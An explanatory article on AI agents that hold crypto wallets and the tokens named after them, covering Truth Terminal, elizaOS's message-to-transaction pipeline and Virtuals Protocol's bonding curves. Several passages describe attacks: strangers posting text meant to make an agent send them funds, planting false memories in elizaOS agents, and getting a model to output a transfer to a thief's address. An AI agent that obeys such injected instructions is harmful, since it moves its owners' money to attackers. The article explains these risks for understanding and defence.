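# AI Agents with Crypto Wallets and Their Tokens, 2024 to 2025

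## What are crypto agents, and where did they come from?

A crypto agent is a computer program that uses a language model to choose actions and that has, or appears to have, the means to spend cryptocurrency. Developers released such programs in large numbers from late 2024 onward, and traders bought and sold tokens that carried the programs' names. In a study of the agents that claimed to invest, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, put the peak value of the tokens at more than $3 billion. (Two of the three authors work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm.)

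Promoters presented many of these programs as traders that worked for themselves. Whether a given program really did so depends mainly on who held its wallet's private key, the secret number used to authorize payments, and what software connected the model's text to those payments.

### Models, keys and contracts

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes software that runs the model in a loop. The software sends the model a description of the situation and a list of permitted actions, which developers call tools. The model returns text that names one of these tools, and the software carries out that action and adds the result to the next description. The agent can do only what its tools allow. For example, a model whose only tool publishes posts on X, formerly Twitter, cannot send money unless the developer adds a tool for making payments.

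Cryptocurrency exists as entries on a blockchain, a ledger of transactions. Many computers, called nodes, each keep an identical copy of it. The ledger records a balance for each address, which is a string of characters, and each address has a matching private key, a very large secret number. To make a payment, software writes a message specifying how much to send from one address to another, then uses the sender's private key to sign it digitally. The nodes can check the signature against the address without seeing the key, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the key. An address and its private key together make a wallet, although NIST (2026), the United States standards institute, uses that word for the software or hardware that stores the keys and signs with them.

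The nodes check the signature and the balance but not the payer's identity, so a program can hold cryptocurrency without a bank's consent. A person or a script can generate a key in a fraction of a second. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that control of the funds comes from possessing the key, not from having an account in a verified person's name. Know-your-customer rules require banks to establish a customer's identity before opening an account, and a program has no identity to verify. In August 2024, PYMNTS quoted Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, as saying, "AI agents cannot get bank accounts, but they can get crypto wallets." He was still making the argument in March 2026, according to FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026).

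Coinbase offers developers software for giving agents wallets, so Armstrong has a stake in this. The claim is also narrower than it sounds. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, list several products that let an agent buy things through ordinary payment networks and a customer's existing bank account. A wallet removes the need for a person or company to hold an account on the agent's behalf, but somebody still has to store the key on a machine. Usually, the operator who runs that machine can also read the key and spend the money.

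Payments from a wallet are also hard to reverse. A bank can often reverse a transfer to the wrong recipient, but once the nodes of a blockchain have agreed to add a transaction, no central authority can remove it. Marino and Juels note that only someone who controlled a majority of the nodes could interfere. The recipient may choose to return the money, but the sender may know nothing about the recipient except an address. However, an exchange that holds its customers' keys can refuse to pay out, and the issuer of a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, can often freeze the coins at a particular address. Neither measure helps much once the money has been converted into another form and moved elsewhere.

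The same paper describes a mistake by an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which ran on the OpenClaw agent software. The agent was supposed to tip someone about $100 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, but it sent tokens worth $450,000.

A blockchain can store programs as well as balances. These programs, called smart contracts, can hold funds and release them by fixed rules when someone calls one of their functions. In most cases, even the author cannot change a smart contract once it is on the blockchain. Tokens are units that smart contracts keep track of. Creating a token takes minutes and very little money, and the creator can give it any name, including that of someone else's chatbot. A token may entitle its holder to something, such as a vote or a share of fees, or to nothing. Traders call a token a memecoin when its price depends on attention rather than on any income or service.

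New tokens mostly trade against a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds two tokens and swaps one for the other with anybody who asks. There is no seller on the other side to haggle with, so a formula has to set the price. In the commonest version the contract keeps the product of its two reserves constant: *x* × *y* = *k*. Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 units of a new token and $100,000 in stablecoins, which makes the price ten cents. A buyer pays in $10,000. To keep the product the same, the pool must now hold about 909,000 tokens, so the buyer receives about 91,000 of them at an average of 11 cents, and the price for the next buyer is a little over 12 cents. (Real pools also take a fee.)

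Selling works the same way in reverse. If someone sold 1,000,000 tokens into the original pool, they would get $50,000, half of what the quoted price implied, and the price would drop to two and a half cents. If a billion of these tokens existed, news reports would multiply that number by ten cents and give a market capitalisation of $100 million, but all the holders together could never get more than $100,000 from the pool. Market capitalisations in the hundreds of millions appear throughout the history of agent tokens, and they likewise don't measure how much holders could cash out.

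### Comment, advice, trading and tokens

In 2024 publicity, "AI agent" covered programs with quite different jobs. Some only posted about markets, memes or themselves, and needed just a social media account. Others recommended trades but left a person to make them. TrueNorth, for instance, can prepare a transaction, but the user has to approve it. A trading agent needs a payment tool and access to a private key so that the model's output can move funds. An agent token is a tradable asset, not a program. It can carry the name of a program that trades, advises or jokes, and its price can rise while that program does nothing.

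Yu and colleagues sorted ten of the better-known investment projects along similar lines. Three traded with pooled money, two followed passive strategies such as earning yield on deposits, and five gave advice or simulated trades. They picked the ten for size and variety, so the proportions are a poor guide to the whole market. Within the sample, an agent's ability to trade was evidently not the only thing that drew people to its token. The token of AIXBT, an advisory agent that posted trading ideas on X, had about 421,000 holders in November 2025, compared with about 101,000 for the token of ai16z, whose agent traded with pooled money.

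The study also lists a program called Truth Terminal under investment advice, though its posts seem closer to commentary. The boom in crypto agents began with Truth Terminal.

### Truth Terminal and GOAT

In March 2024, Andy Ayrey, the founder of a digital consultancy, started a side project called Infinite Backrooms, in which two copies of Claude 3 Opus, an AI model from Anthropic, talked to each other without supervision. The conversations drifted toward "goatse", an obscene picture that had circulated on the internet since the 1990s, and in April Ayrey published a mock-scholarly paper, with Claude as co-author, on the religion the models had made out of it. On 17 June he opened an X account for a second project, Truth Terminal. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* gives the chronology. In *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024),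 who had followed the account from the start, writes that it ran on a version of Llama 70b, a model whose weights anyone can download, which Ayrey had trained further on his own conversations with Claude Opus. Truth Terminal posted jokes, obscenities and a great deal about the goatse religion.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found the account in July and began bargaining with it in public. The bot's replies included requests for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further tuning and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", as International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported. They also mentioned a plan to launch a token. Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the account had posted and called it a grant to the bot. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, a sceptical account from a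 crypto news site, argues that he knowingly gave the money to Ayrey. That description is more accurate, because Ayrey ran the program and could switch it off at any moment.

The bot never launched its own token. On 10 October someone else, who has not been identified, created Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on pump.fun, a website for making memecoins on Solana. Ayrey said that neither he nor Truth Terminal had made it, although Lazar notes that he had hinted in August at doing something similar. Even Andreessen's firm credited "an anonymous developer" in the notes to a podcast episode (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024, in *Truth Terminal*).

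The bot's role was to promote GOAT. A user of X invited it to post a Solana address where people could send it some of the new coin. It replied with one, then endorsed GOAT to its followers. Some strangers bought the coin and others sent tokens to the address as gifts. By 20 October the bot's wallet held about 1.93 million GOAT, worth a million dollars at 52 cents each. The price later touched 85 cents, for a market capitalisation of almost $900 million. Lazar thought enough people were trading by then that the bot could have sold its holding for a good part of its paper value, which is not true of most memecoins. Blockworks put the combined holdings of Ayrey and the bot at about 0.3 percent of the supply, all of it received as gifts rather than earned through skilled trading.

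A different account spread faster. One widely read post, which the Daily Dot quoted, said that an AI agent with Andreessen's money had "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. The post confused the AI commentator with the token and presented the two as a single AI trader.

Ayrey said that Truth Terminal "writes all of its own tweets" and that he put no messages into its prompts, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Blockworks reported that he approved the posts, and Lazar reported that he filtered out racist ones and chose which posts by other people the bot would answer. These accounts are compatible, because a model run many times on one prompt produces many different texts, and a person who picks among them can steer the outcome a long way without writing any of it. In an interview, CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*,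 Ayrey explained that the model generates several possible continuations and he selects among the branches, working toward whatever is new. He added that he was unsure the word "agent" fitted.

Traders cared about this question. On 20 October the account misspelled "groups". Many followers decided that a human must be writing the posts, because a machine would not make a typing error, and GOAT fell by nearly 60 percent, to 21 cents. Ayrey replied that the model's spelling got worse the longer it read other people's posts. He was right that the error proved nothing, since language models do reproduce misspellings. Nothing about the token itself had changed, so the fall suggests that buyers thought they were paying for a token tied to a machine that wrote its own posts.

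There was less room for argument about the money. Ayrey said publicly that he controlled the wallet and meant to transfer it to a legal entity. He personally held another 1.25 million GOAT and said he had not traded any of it. Many people tried to get the bot to send them its funds by writing posts that the model might take for instructions. Lazar points out that this was futile because the bot could act only through Ayrey.

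Ayrey was a weak point in other ways. Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website* reports that when the bot was supposed to set up a website for GOAT, it needed Ayrey's login codes to register the domain name and a person to fix a fault at the registrar. In the meantime, a thief took over the site and used it to steal from visitors. The article adds that Ayrey said a hacker took over his X account on 28 October and used it to draw about $400,000 into a scam token.

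Qu and colleagues later proposed a scale for the independence of agents. At the first level, a human sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, computing and means of payment, and can shut it down. At the second, the agent controls its own funds and its expected revenue covers its running costs. Truth Terminal was at the first level, even though it had a million dollars.

### From one bot to a market

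Imitators took up the legend within weeks. The main events of the following months ran in this order:

- **October 2024:** Virtuals Protocol, a platform for creating agents, began to issue agent tokens at prices that followed a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy.
- **October to November 2024:** ai16z, whose name is a pun on Andreessen's firm, attracted investors as a fund under AI management, though Protos' *Marc Andreessen's crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* objected that people made the trades. Its developers' agent software later took the name elizaOS.
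- **November 2024:** Freysa opened, a game in which players paid to try to talk an agent out of its funds.
- **January 2025:** The combined market capitalisation of agent tokens reached its peak, and a collapse followed.
- **March 2025:** An attacker got about $100,000 in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, out of AIXBT's wallet.

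## How does an elizaOS agent turn a message into a transaction?

elizaOS is a framework: ready-made code that a developer downloads, configures and runs to produce an agent. The team behind ai16z wrote it in the programming language TypeScript and published the source for anyone to copy. Until the end of January 2025 its name was Eliza. Because the code is public, it is possible to trace each step between a stranger's message and a payment on a blockchain, and to see which steps a language model decides and which ordinary code decides.

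### The parts of an agent

A developer starts with a character file, which sets out the agent's name, personality and knowledge. Software modules provide the agent's other functions, and ElizaOS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which dates from the project's ai16z period, lists the main kinds. Modules called clients connect the agent to platforms such as X, Discord and Telegram and handle each platform's message format.

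Providers gather information and add it to the prompt, the text that the model receives. One provider adds the recent conversation, another the character's description, and another the time. An agent with a Solana wallet also has a provider that adds the wallet's total value, the balance of each token and the current price of SOL. The model has no other information about the wallet, so if the provider supplies a wrong price, the model uses it.

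Actions are elizaOS's version of the tools described earlier. According to ElizaOS, each action has a name, a description, examples, a validation function that checks whether the action can currently run, and a handler, which is the code that carries it out. Every agent with the standard setup gets 13 basic actions for communication, chat rooms, settings and media.

Evaluators run after the agent replies. They extract facts from the conversation and save them to a database, which is the agent's memory. Providers can put those facts into later prompts. Researchers later attacked elizaOS agents by planting false text in this memory.

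A plugin is a package that adds modules of any of these kinds. Everything to do with blockchains comes in plugins.

### From a request to a signed transaction

Suppose that a developer has installed the Solana plugin and that somebody on Discord writes to the agent, "swap 1 SOL for BONK". (BONK is a memecoin.) ElizaOS's *Message Processing Flow* sets out how the framework handles any message, and ElizaOS's *Developer Guide* prints sample code for the Solana plugin. Put together, they give this sequence:

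1. The Discord client passes the message to the runtime, the program that runs the agent's loop. Code checks that the agent did not write the message itself and saves it to memory.
2. If the message is a private one, code sends it on for an answer. In a public channel, a small language model reads the recent conversation and decides whether the agent should respond or stay silent.
3. Code runs the providers and assembles a prompt with the character, the recent messages, the wallet's balances and the list of available actions.
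4. A larger language model returns its reasoning, the names of one or more actions and a text for the user. In this case it should name the swap action. If the reasoning or the action is missing, code asks again, up to three times.
5. Code starts the handler of the swap action. The handler calls a language model once more, to fill in a short form: which token to sell, how much of it, which token to buy, and how much slippage to accept. Slippage is the shortfall between the quoted amount and the amount that arrives. The form's default limit is one percent.
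6. Code finds the address of the BONK token and asks Jupiter for a quote. Jupiter is a service that searches Solana's liquidity pools for the best route from one token to another.
7. Code sends the quote back to Jupiter with the agent's address, and Jupiter returns a transaction that lacks only a signature. Code signs it with the private key and sends it to a Solana node.
8. Code waits for the network to confirm the transaction, then posts a reply with the amounts. The evaluators run and update the memory.

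A language model therefore decides whether to answer, what kind of action the user wants and what the details are. Code handles the price, the key and the network. The sample code doesn't require a person to approve the trade, and it sends nothing back to the model between the quote and the signature, so the model never receives the price the agent is about to pay.

The slippage limit protects the agent if the price worsens after the quote. If Jupiter quotes 2,000,000 BONK for 1 SOL, a one percent limit makes the transaction fail when it would deliver fewer than 1,980,000. The limit doesn't protect against a quote that was poor to begin with. The large sale in the earlier pool example would stay within the limit, because Jupiter would have quoted the true proceeds of $50,000 from the start. ElizaOS's *defi operations flow*, an outline of the same process, includes a check on how far the trade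 would move the price, but the swap handler printed in the developer guide goes from the quote to the swap without that check.

Errors can also happen when the model fills in the form. It uses the recent messages, which in a busy channel may come from several people discussing several tokens. The amount can be a number or the word "all", so if the model writes "all" instead of "1", the agent sells every SOL in the wallet instead of one.

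The validation function for the guide's transfer action, which sends tokens to an address, checks only whether the developer has set a private key. The code does not check who wrote the message, so a developer who wants the agent to obey only its owner has to add that rule. ElizaOS advises developers to verify recipients' addresses, cap slippage at five percent and ask the user for confirmation when slippage is high, but it leaves much of this work to them.

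This was also true of an earlier release of the plugin, version 0.25.6-alpha.1. Besides swaps, that release had actions for placing a buy order whose size depended on the agent's "conviction" and for creating a new token on pump.fun and buying some of it. ElizaOS recommended maximum transaction amounts and daily trading limits, but the eight settings in its sample configuration include neither. It also recommended "transaction rollback mechanisms", but developers cannot reverse a payment once Solana has confirmed it.

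### Where the private key sits

The developer normally gives the agent its private key as an environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the computer it runs on. When the agent starts, the Solana plugin loads the key and keeps it in the program's memory. The wallet provider includes balances in the prompt sent to the model, but not the key. Asking the agent to reveal its key should therefore fail, unless some other part of the software has copied the key into a prompt or a log.

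A thief can steal funds without the wallet's private key by getting the model to output the transfer action with the thief's address as the recipient. The plugin will then sign the payment.

The operator can still read the key, load it into an ordinary wallet app and trade by hand. The blockchain would record the same address and an equally valid signature. The usual proposal for preventing this is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which code it is running and keep a key from the machine's operator. The early Solana plugin advertised support for one, but developers had to opt in.

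The plugin can also run without a private key. ElizaOS's *Overview* of the plugin explains that a developer can supply only the public key, from which the address is derived, and the agent can then read balances and prices but cannot spend or sell anything.

### Many elizaOS agents could not trade

Developers have to install the Solana plugin separately. In the sample character file in ElizaOS's *Examples*, the software loads the plugin only if it finds a private key. Without the plugin, the character still runs and talks. Yu and colleagues counted more than 90 plugins in the project's registry and stress that trading is optional, so an agent's use of elizaOS is not evidence that it can send a transaction.

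The number of copies of the framework is a poor guide for the same reason. Blockworks' *Stanford lab partners with team behind ‘ai16z’ AI agent project* reported that developers had made about 1,400 copies of the code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, but a copy might run a trading agent, a customer-service bot or nothing.

Outsiders can't settle the question by looking at a particular agent, either. An operator's configuration is not public, even though the framework's code is. Anyone who knows the agent's address can see every payment from it, but Yu and colleagues point out that this record does not show whether the software started a payment or a person signed it manually. Telling these cases apart would require proof of which program controlled the key and who else had access to it.

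### ai16z and its artificial investor

ai16z, which made the framework known, was a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group whose members pool money and control it through a token, usually by voting. Shaw Walters, a developer known online as Shaw, launched it on 24 October 2024 on daos.fun, a website where anyone could raise money for a small investment fund. According to Solana Compass' *DAOs.fun*, ai16z raised about 420.69 SOL. CryptoSlate's *AI16z rebrands into ElizaOS as adoption grows* gives the sum as $75,000.

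Contributors received ai16z tokens, which, unlike GOAT, came with some rights. Holders could take part in the DAO's decisions, and the fund was due to close on 24 October 2025 and distribute its holdings among them. The FAQ also shows that the token was still "mintable" at first, so someone could create more and dilute the existing holders. The project replied that no one could do this alone and that it was working on a fix.

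The price had little to do with the right to the fund's assets. Three days after the launch, Marc Andreessen posted about the fund, and its market capitalisation peaked at $96.6 million. The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024) put the fund's assets at around $1 million, so a buyer at the peak paid a dollar for about one cent's worth of assets. Most of the assets were degenai, the token of another of Walters's agents, Degen Spartan AI. The market capitalisation had fallen by almost half by the time the article appeared.

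The attraction was the planned fund manager, a chatbot modelled on Andreessen that the project called AI Marc or Marc AIndreessen. Anyone could pitch to it, and according to the FAQ, it would invest in a project "if you make a convincing argument."

AI Marc was to use a "marketplace of trust" to decide whom to believe. Members of the DAO would recommend tokens in a chat. The software would work out how much money the agent would have made by following each tip, then raise or lower that member's trust score. ElizaOS's *Marc AIndreeson*, a page of project notes, gives the scores a range from 0 to 1 and describes a public leaderboard that shows usernames but no wallets. In notes on an online discussion, ai16z recorded that a wrong tip would lower a member's score only slightly if offered with little confidence, but badly damage it if offered with confidence. The agent would give more weight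 to tips from members with high scores, and The Block reported that members' token holdings would count as well.

This is a sensible way to find people with good judgement if they are trying to help. But a member who already owns a token profits when the fund buys it, even if the fund loses money. Such a member could earn a good score with honest tips, then use it once to sell the fund a worthless token. The developers' notes list gaming, collusion and unequal information as risks, and propose remedies such as having members stake their reputation and looking for anomalies.

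The simulated trades do not move the market as real ones would. In the pool example, a simulation that used the displayed price would have credited the agent with 100,000 tokens for the $10,000 purchase, instead of about 91,000. The difference is greatest for small, new tokens, the kind members were likely to recommend. Unless the simulation corrected for this, a tip could earn a high score even if the fund could not have made the trade at a profit.

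The FAQ also said the agents would publish their reasoning before they traded. Anyone who read that reasoning quickly enough could have bought the token first and sold it to the fund at a higher price.

### What existed and what was a plan

AI Marc could not trade at launch. Notes that ai16z (2024) published the next day describe live coding to give the bot what it needed to trade: wallet balances, token prices, market data and a swap action. According to the notes, the DAO had also received a large amount of degenai, which AI Marc would hold and "eventually trade with".

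The project announced three phases: infrastructure tests, paper trading on a simulated order book without real money, and live trading. At the time, the agents were running on test servers and developers' own computers. They were later to move to a trusted execution environment that would generate the private keys itself, so that the developers could not control them. According to the FAQ, humans would influence the agents' decisions to buy and sell memecoins "for now".

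The developers did build the framework, the swap action and a component for calculating trust scores, which they included in the early Solana plugin together with a simulation mode. Some real trading seems to have followed. The project notes describe a "liquidation phase" for selling tokens that the fund held, with two rules:

- If a token's trading volume over 24 hours was below $500,000, the software would sell at most $500 of it at a time, at intervals of at least five hours.
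- If the volume was higher, the software would wait for someone to buy the token and then sell an amount equal to 20 to 40 percent of that purchase.

Seventy percent of the profits went into ai16z's own token, with more than 200,000 tokens bought so far, according to the notes. Selling small amounts and selling only when others are buying are standard ways to keep the price from collapsing. A short script can follow these rules without a language model. They also require none of the investment judgement that AI Marc was supposed to learn from Andreessen's writings and the members' tips.

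This may explain why accounts of the agent conflict. Walters told ChainCatcher that an autonomous investment agent was already running and that "Marc" was conducting trades. Blockworks said the DAO's assets were "set to be traded" by the bot and the marketplace of trust was still to come. Both could be accurate if Walters was counting sales made by fixed rules as trades. The developers later told Yu and colleagues that language models could not trade well without human insight.

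### A new name, a new token and the framework in 2026

The project's joke name, ai16z, caused trouble once large sums were involved. Chris Dixon, a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, said on a podcast that the firm had no connection with ai16z and had asked it to choose another name. He said the existing name was causing "a little bit of confusion", according to Unchained's *ai16z is rebranding as elizaos after request from venture firm a16z*. Walters announced the change to ElizaOS on the project's Discord channel and then on X. ForkLog dates the X post to 28 January 2025. Walters publicly attributed the change to the project's growth and its need for a stronger identity.

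The token was trading at $0.61 by then, after losing half its price in a week, according to CryptoSlate. CryptoSlate also reported that the fund's assets had grown 300-fold in three months, which would have brought the original $75,000 to about $22 million. Yu and colleagues found about $139,000 under the agent's management on 30 November 2025. The two figures may cover different wallets or be based on different token valuations, and the second dates from five weeks after the fund was due to close, so the difference between them is not a measure of trading losses.

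An elizaOS agent does not need the project's token to make a swap. In the request for BONK, the agent paid in SOL, and no step required ai16z or the token that replaced it. The ai16z token kept its name for some months after the project changed its own. Miller (2025) reported in *Eliza Labs Transitions to $elizaOS* that Eliza Labs, the company behind the framework, began replacing ai16z with a new token called elizaOS in September 2025. The new token could move between Solana, Ethereum and Base, a blockchain run by Coinbase, and Miller repeated the company's claim that this would help autonomous agents operate across networks.

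In February 2026, ElizaOS (2026) reported a major rewrite of the Solana plugin's transaction code. Developers could now use two data services, Birdeye and Helius, without their own accounts by going through Eliza Cloud, the project's hosted service. This makes an agent easier to set up but adds another intermediary between the agent and the prices in its prompt.

The framework has also become more general. Its listed plugins now include speech synthesis and a music player, and it comes with a user interface and hosting tools alongside the runtime. Trading is still an add-on. ElizaOS also has a version of the Solana plugin in the Rust programming language, with two actions, transfer and swap.

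## How does Virtuals Protocol turn an agent into a token?

On Virtuals Protocol, a platform on the Base blockchain, the token usually came before the agent during the boom. Anyone could create a token under an agent's name, and the platform's own agent software became available only if the token sold well enough. With elizaOS, by contrast, a developer can download the software and run an agent without issuing a token.

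Virtuals grew out of an earlier project called PathDAO and took its present name in late 2023, according to Coin Bureau's *Virtuals Protocol Review 2026* (2026). Cerebral Valley's *Virtuals is building the co-ownership layer for AI agents* (2024), an interview with co-founder Jansen Teng, introduced it as a place where people could jointly own agents that acted autonomously, controlled live wallets and earned revenue. Code4rena, where researchers compete for bounties by finding flaws in smart contracts, reviewed 43 of the platform's contracts in April and May 2025. Its report, Code4rena's *Virtuals Protocol* (2025), prints much of their code, which readers can compare with the interview's description.

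### Creating the token

Virtuals had sold agent tokens before the boom, but *Virtuals Fun* (Eren, 2024) describes two problems with those sales. Bots bought the first tokens the moment they appeared and later sold them to slower buyers, which traders call sniping. The pools also held so little money that early buyers' own purchases drove up the price they paid. Around the end of October 2024, Virtuals replaced this process with a launchpad called Virtuals Fun, which worked much like pump.fun, the site where GOAT had appeared.

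To launch a token, a creator gave it a name, a ticker symbol and a description and paid 100 VIRTUAL, the platform's own currency. That was about $150 at the price Pear by Virtuals used in its guide. The creator could also buy the token before anyone else.

None of this required a working agent. One test in the Code4rena report launches a token called Cat with the description "cat memecoin" and four blank links. The auditors refer to newly launched tokens as memecoins. A contract on Base cannot inspect a language model on somebody's server, so Virtuals could not have made it check for a working agent.

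Eren reports that Virtuals unlocked an agent's features, such as posting on X and holding a wallet, only as its token's market capitalisation rose. The newsletter writer tpan, in *The AI Agent Cambrian Explosion pt. 2*, says an agent began to run its own X account at $629,760. This makes some sense because running a language model costs money and most new tokens find few buyers. But it meant that the earliest buyers were paying for a name and the expectation that the agent would gain these features later.

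Standard contracts did protect buyers from one kind of fraud. On an open exchange, a token's author can write a contract that lets people buy but not sell. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026), a study of pump.fun, notes that every token there uses the same contract and starts from the same conditions, which rules out such tricks. Virtuals Fun had the same advantage. Buyers still had to judge the creator, but they did not have to read new code for each token.

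### The bonding curve

The launch contract sets prices by the constant-product rule from the earlier pool example, *x* × *y* = *k*, where *x* is now the amount of VIRTUAL in the pool and *y* the number of agent tokens. A new token's pool holds no VIRTUAL, which would make the token's price zero, so the contract calculates as though the pool already held some. Mobula, which documents the same method at pump.fun, explains that this notional reserve stops the first buyer from taking the entire supply for very little money.

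This illustrative example leaves out fees. The pool starts with a notional 10,000 VIRTUAL and 1 billion tokens, so *k* is 10 trillion. Two people, A and B, buy tokens and then sell them.

| Step | VIRTUAL in the pool | Tokens in the pool | Price of a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 1,000 million | 10 VIRTUAL |
| A pays 10,000 VIRTUAL | 20,000 | 500 million | 40 VIRTUAL |
| B pays 10,000 VIRTUAL | 30,000 | 333.3 million | 90 VIRTUAL |
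| A sells 500 million tokens | 12,000 | 833.3 million | 14.4 VIRTUAL |
| B sells 166.7 million tokens | 10,000 | 1,000 million | 10 VIRTUAL |

A's payment doubles the VIRTUAL in the pool, so the number of tokens in the pool has to halve. A receives 500 million tokens, and the price rises fourfold. B then pays the same amount and receives only 166.7 million.

A sells first. This brings the pool back to 833.3 million tokens, at which the rule requires it to hold 12,000 VIRTUAL, so the contract pays A the other 18,000. When B sells, B receives only the 2,000 left above the notional reserve. A has gained the 8,000 VIRTUAL that B lost, although the agent has earned nothing.

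The order of the sales determined how A and B divided the 20,000 VIRTUAL they had put in. If B had sold first, each would have received 10,000.

Holders as a group can take out more money than they put in only if money also comes in from outside. For example, an agent with paying customers could use its income to buy its own token. Without such income, any profit earlier buyers take out comes from later buyers.

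The real curve was steeper. According to Pear by Virtuals, a creator who spent 2,000 VIRTUAL at launch got 24.8 percent of the supply and raised the token's market capitalisation to 10,600 VIRTUAL. Both numbers fit a constant-product curve with a notional reserve of 6,000 VIRTUAL and a one percent fee. On that curve, purchases of 42,000 VIRTUAL would remove 87.5 percent of the supply from the pool and raise the market capitalisation from 6,000 to 384,000 VIRTUAL, a 64-fold increase. At $1.64 per VIRTUAL, roughly the price when tpan was writing, 384,000 VIRTUAL is worth $629,760, exactly the figure in the newsletter.

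### The move to a public pool

A token leaves the launch contract once buyers have paid in 42,000 VIRTUAL, a step Virtuals calls graduation. VaderAI's *Graduation*, a guide by one of the platform's larger agent projects, values that sum at about $63,000, or $1.50 per VIRTUAL. At that price, the token's market capitalisation would be $576,000, about nine times what buyers had paid in.

On graduation, code moves trading to Uniswap V2, a public exchange made up of liquidity pools. Datawallet's *What is Virtuals Protocol?* explains that the platform then creates a billion new agent tokens and pairs them with VIRTUAL in the new pool. To replace the tokens people bought on the curve, a function printed by Code4rena destroys a holder's old balance and gives them the same number of new tokens.

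Anyone who deposits funds in a Uniswap pool receives LP tokens, which they can later exchange for a share of the pool's reserves. In many memecoin frauds, the creator keeps the LP tokens, waits for buyers to add money and then uses them to empty the pool. Virtuals locks the LP tokens for ten years to prevent this. Holders of the agent's token can still sell it to the pool for VIRTUAL, so the pool can lose most of its VIRTUAL despite the lock.

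A creator could bring about graduation alone, so it was not necessarily a sign of public demand. VaderAI notes that the 42,000 VIRTUAL could come from many buyers over time or from the creator in the first transaction. It adds that traders usually took the creator's purchase as proof of commitment and that snipers bought immediately. AIXBT and Vader, the two largest agents native to the platform, both started below the threshold, as what Virtuals called prototypes.

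Code4rena's researchers found a cheaper way to graduate a token, using a flash loan, which needs no security because the borrower takes it out and repays it within a single blockchain transaction. A creator could borrow VIRTUAL, buy enough tokens to trigger graduation, exchange them for the new tokens, sell those into the new Uniswap pool and repay the loan. This would cost little more than the fees. The token could then qualify for a share of the platform's rewards without any outside buyers. The researchers recommend a delay before holders can exchange their tokens, which would make it impossible to repay the loan in the same transaction.

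In early January 2025, close to the market's peak, a researcher known as Jinu described a flaw that could have stopped tokens from reaching Uniswap, according to Lim's *Virtuals Protocol Patches Bug Flagged By Security Researcher*. Virtuals fixed it quickly and promised to pay for future bug reports. Its bug bounty programme opened on 31 July, with rewards of up to $200,000, according to Immunefi's *Virtuals Protocol* (2025).

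Code4rena also found that the curve's buy and sell functions lacked a slippage limit like the one in the elizaOS swap, so a buyer would get however many tokens the formula gave when the trade went through.

### Who receives the trading fee

Virtuals takes one percent of each trade, but accounts differ on who received that fee while a token was still on the curve. Forkast reports that 70 percent went to the creator and 30 percent to the platform. In the code that Code4rena reviewed, the fee from a curve trade goes to a tax account and then to the platform's treasury. The auditors mention trading fees for creators only for "sentient" agents, Virtuals' term for those that have graduated. The code is the better evidence for spring 2025, although Virtuals may have changed the rule at other times. Coin Bureau describes the 70/30 split as normal on the standard launch route in October 2026.

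The four trades in the example add up to 40,000 VIRTUAL. A one percent fee would cost A and B a total of about 400, and a creator with a 70 percent share would collect 280 of that. The creator gets this whether the price rises or falls, and whether or not the agent does anything. A creator can also direct fees to the agent's wallet to pay for its computing, so a heavily traded token could keep an agent with no customers running.

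### The agent's account and its planner

When an agent graduates, a contract called the agent factory also creates a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique token that represents the agent on the blockchain. A standard called ERC-6551 allows an NFT to have its own account for holding funds. Yu and colleagues explain that the NFT serves as the agent's identity and the attached account as its wallet.

This wallet differs from the one in the elizaOS example, where a private key controlled the address directly. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such accounts with smart-contract accounts, which can have their own rules for who may authorise a payment. An ERC-6551 account is a smart contract, and by default whoever owns the NFT controls it. In the code that Code4rena prints, the factory sends the new NFT to an address labelled "vault" and separately records the creator as the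 agent's founder. Somebody still has to hold a private key that can control the account, so the account's existence doesn't show that a model decides how to spend the money.

Customers could pay into this account. One of the contracts lets a user send a prompt to an agent along with a payment, which goes to the agent's address. Code4rena found that when a user prompted several agents at once, a bug could send a payment to the wrong agent or to an address that nobody controls. Virtuals marked the finding as "informative".

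GAME (Generative Autonomous Multimodal Entities) is the software that directs a graduated agent. It divides decisions between two levels. A planner uses the agent's goal and current situation to pick one of several workers, each specialising in one kind of task. The worker then runs a series of functions, which can include blockchain transactions. If the goal were to attract followers, the planner might choose the worker that handles X, and this worker might search for relevant posts, reply to one and send its author a small tip. In the elizaOS swap, by comparison, the user decided what to do.

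Eren describes separate supporting components for interpreting incoming text and images, handling conversation, and operating the wallet, plus a memory that stores experiences for later decisions. The results of each action go back to the planner. Luna, the platform's best-known agent, used this kind of setup to send its own token to X users who had put a Base address in their profiles.

Trading is optional here too. Yu and colleagues report that outside developers contribute the plugins that enable it, and that each agent's developer decides which to install. GAME was a benefit of graduation, but developers did not have to give their agents any tasks that used it.

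### What a holder owns

Eren wrote that revenue from an agent would flow to its "co-owners", the people who held its token. The contracts don't do this automatically. An agent's funds sit in the account attached to the NFT, which token holders do not own. Each agent also has a DAO that can vote on proposals, but votes come from staking LP tokens, which means depositing the receipts for the Uniswap pool in another contract. Buying the agent's token does not by itself give a person a vote.

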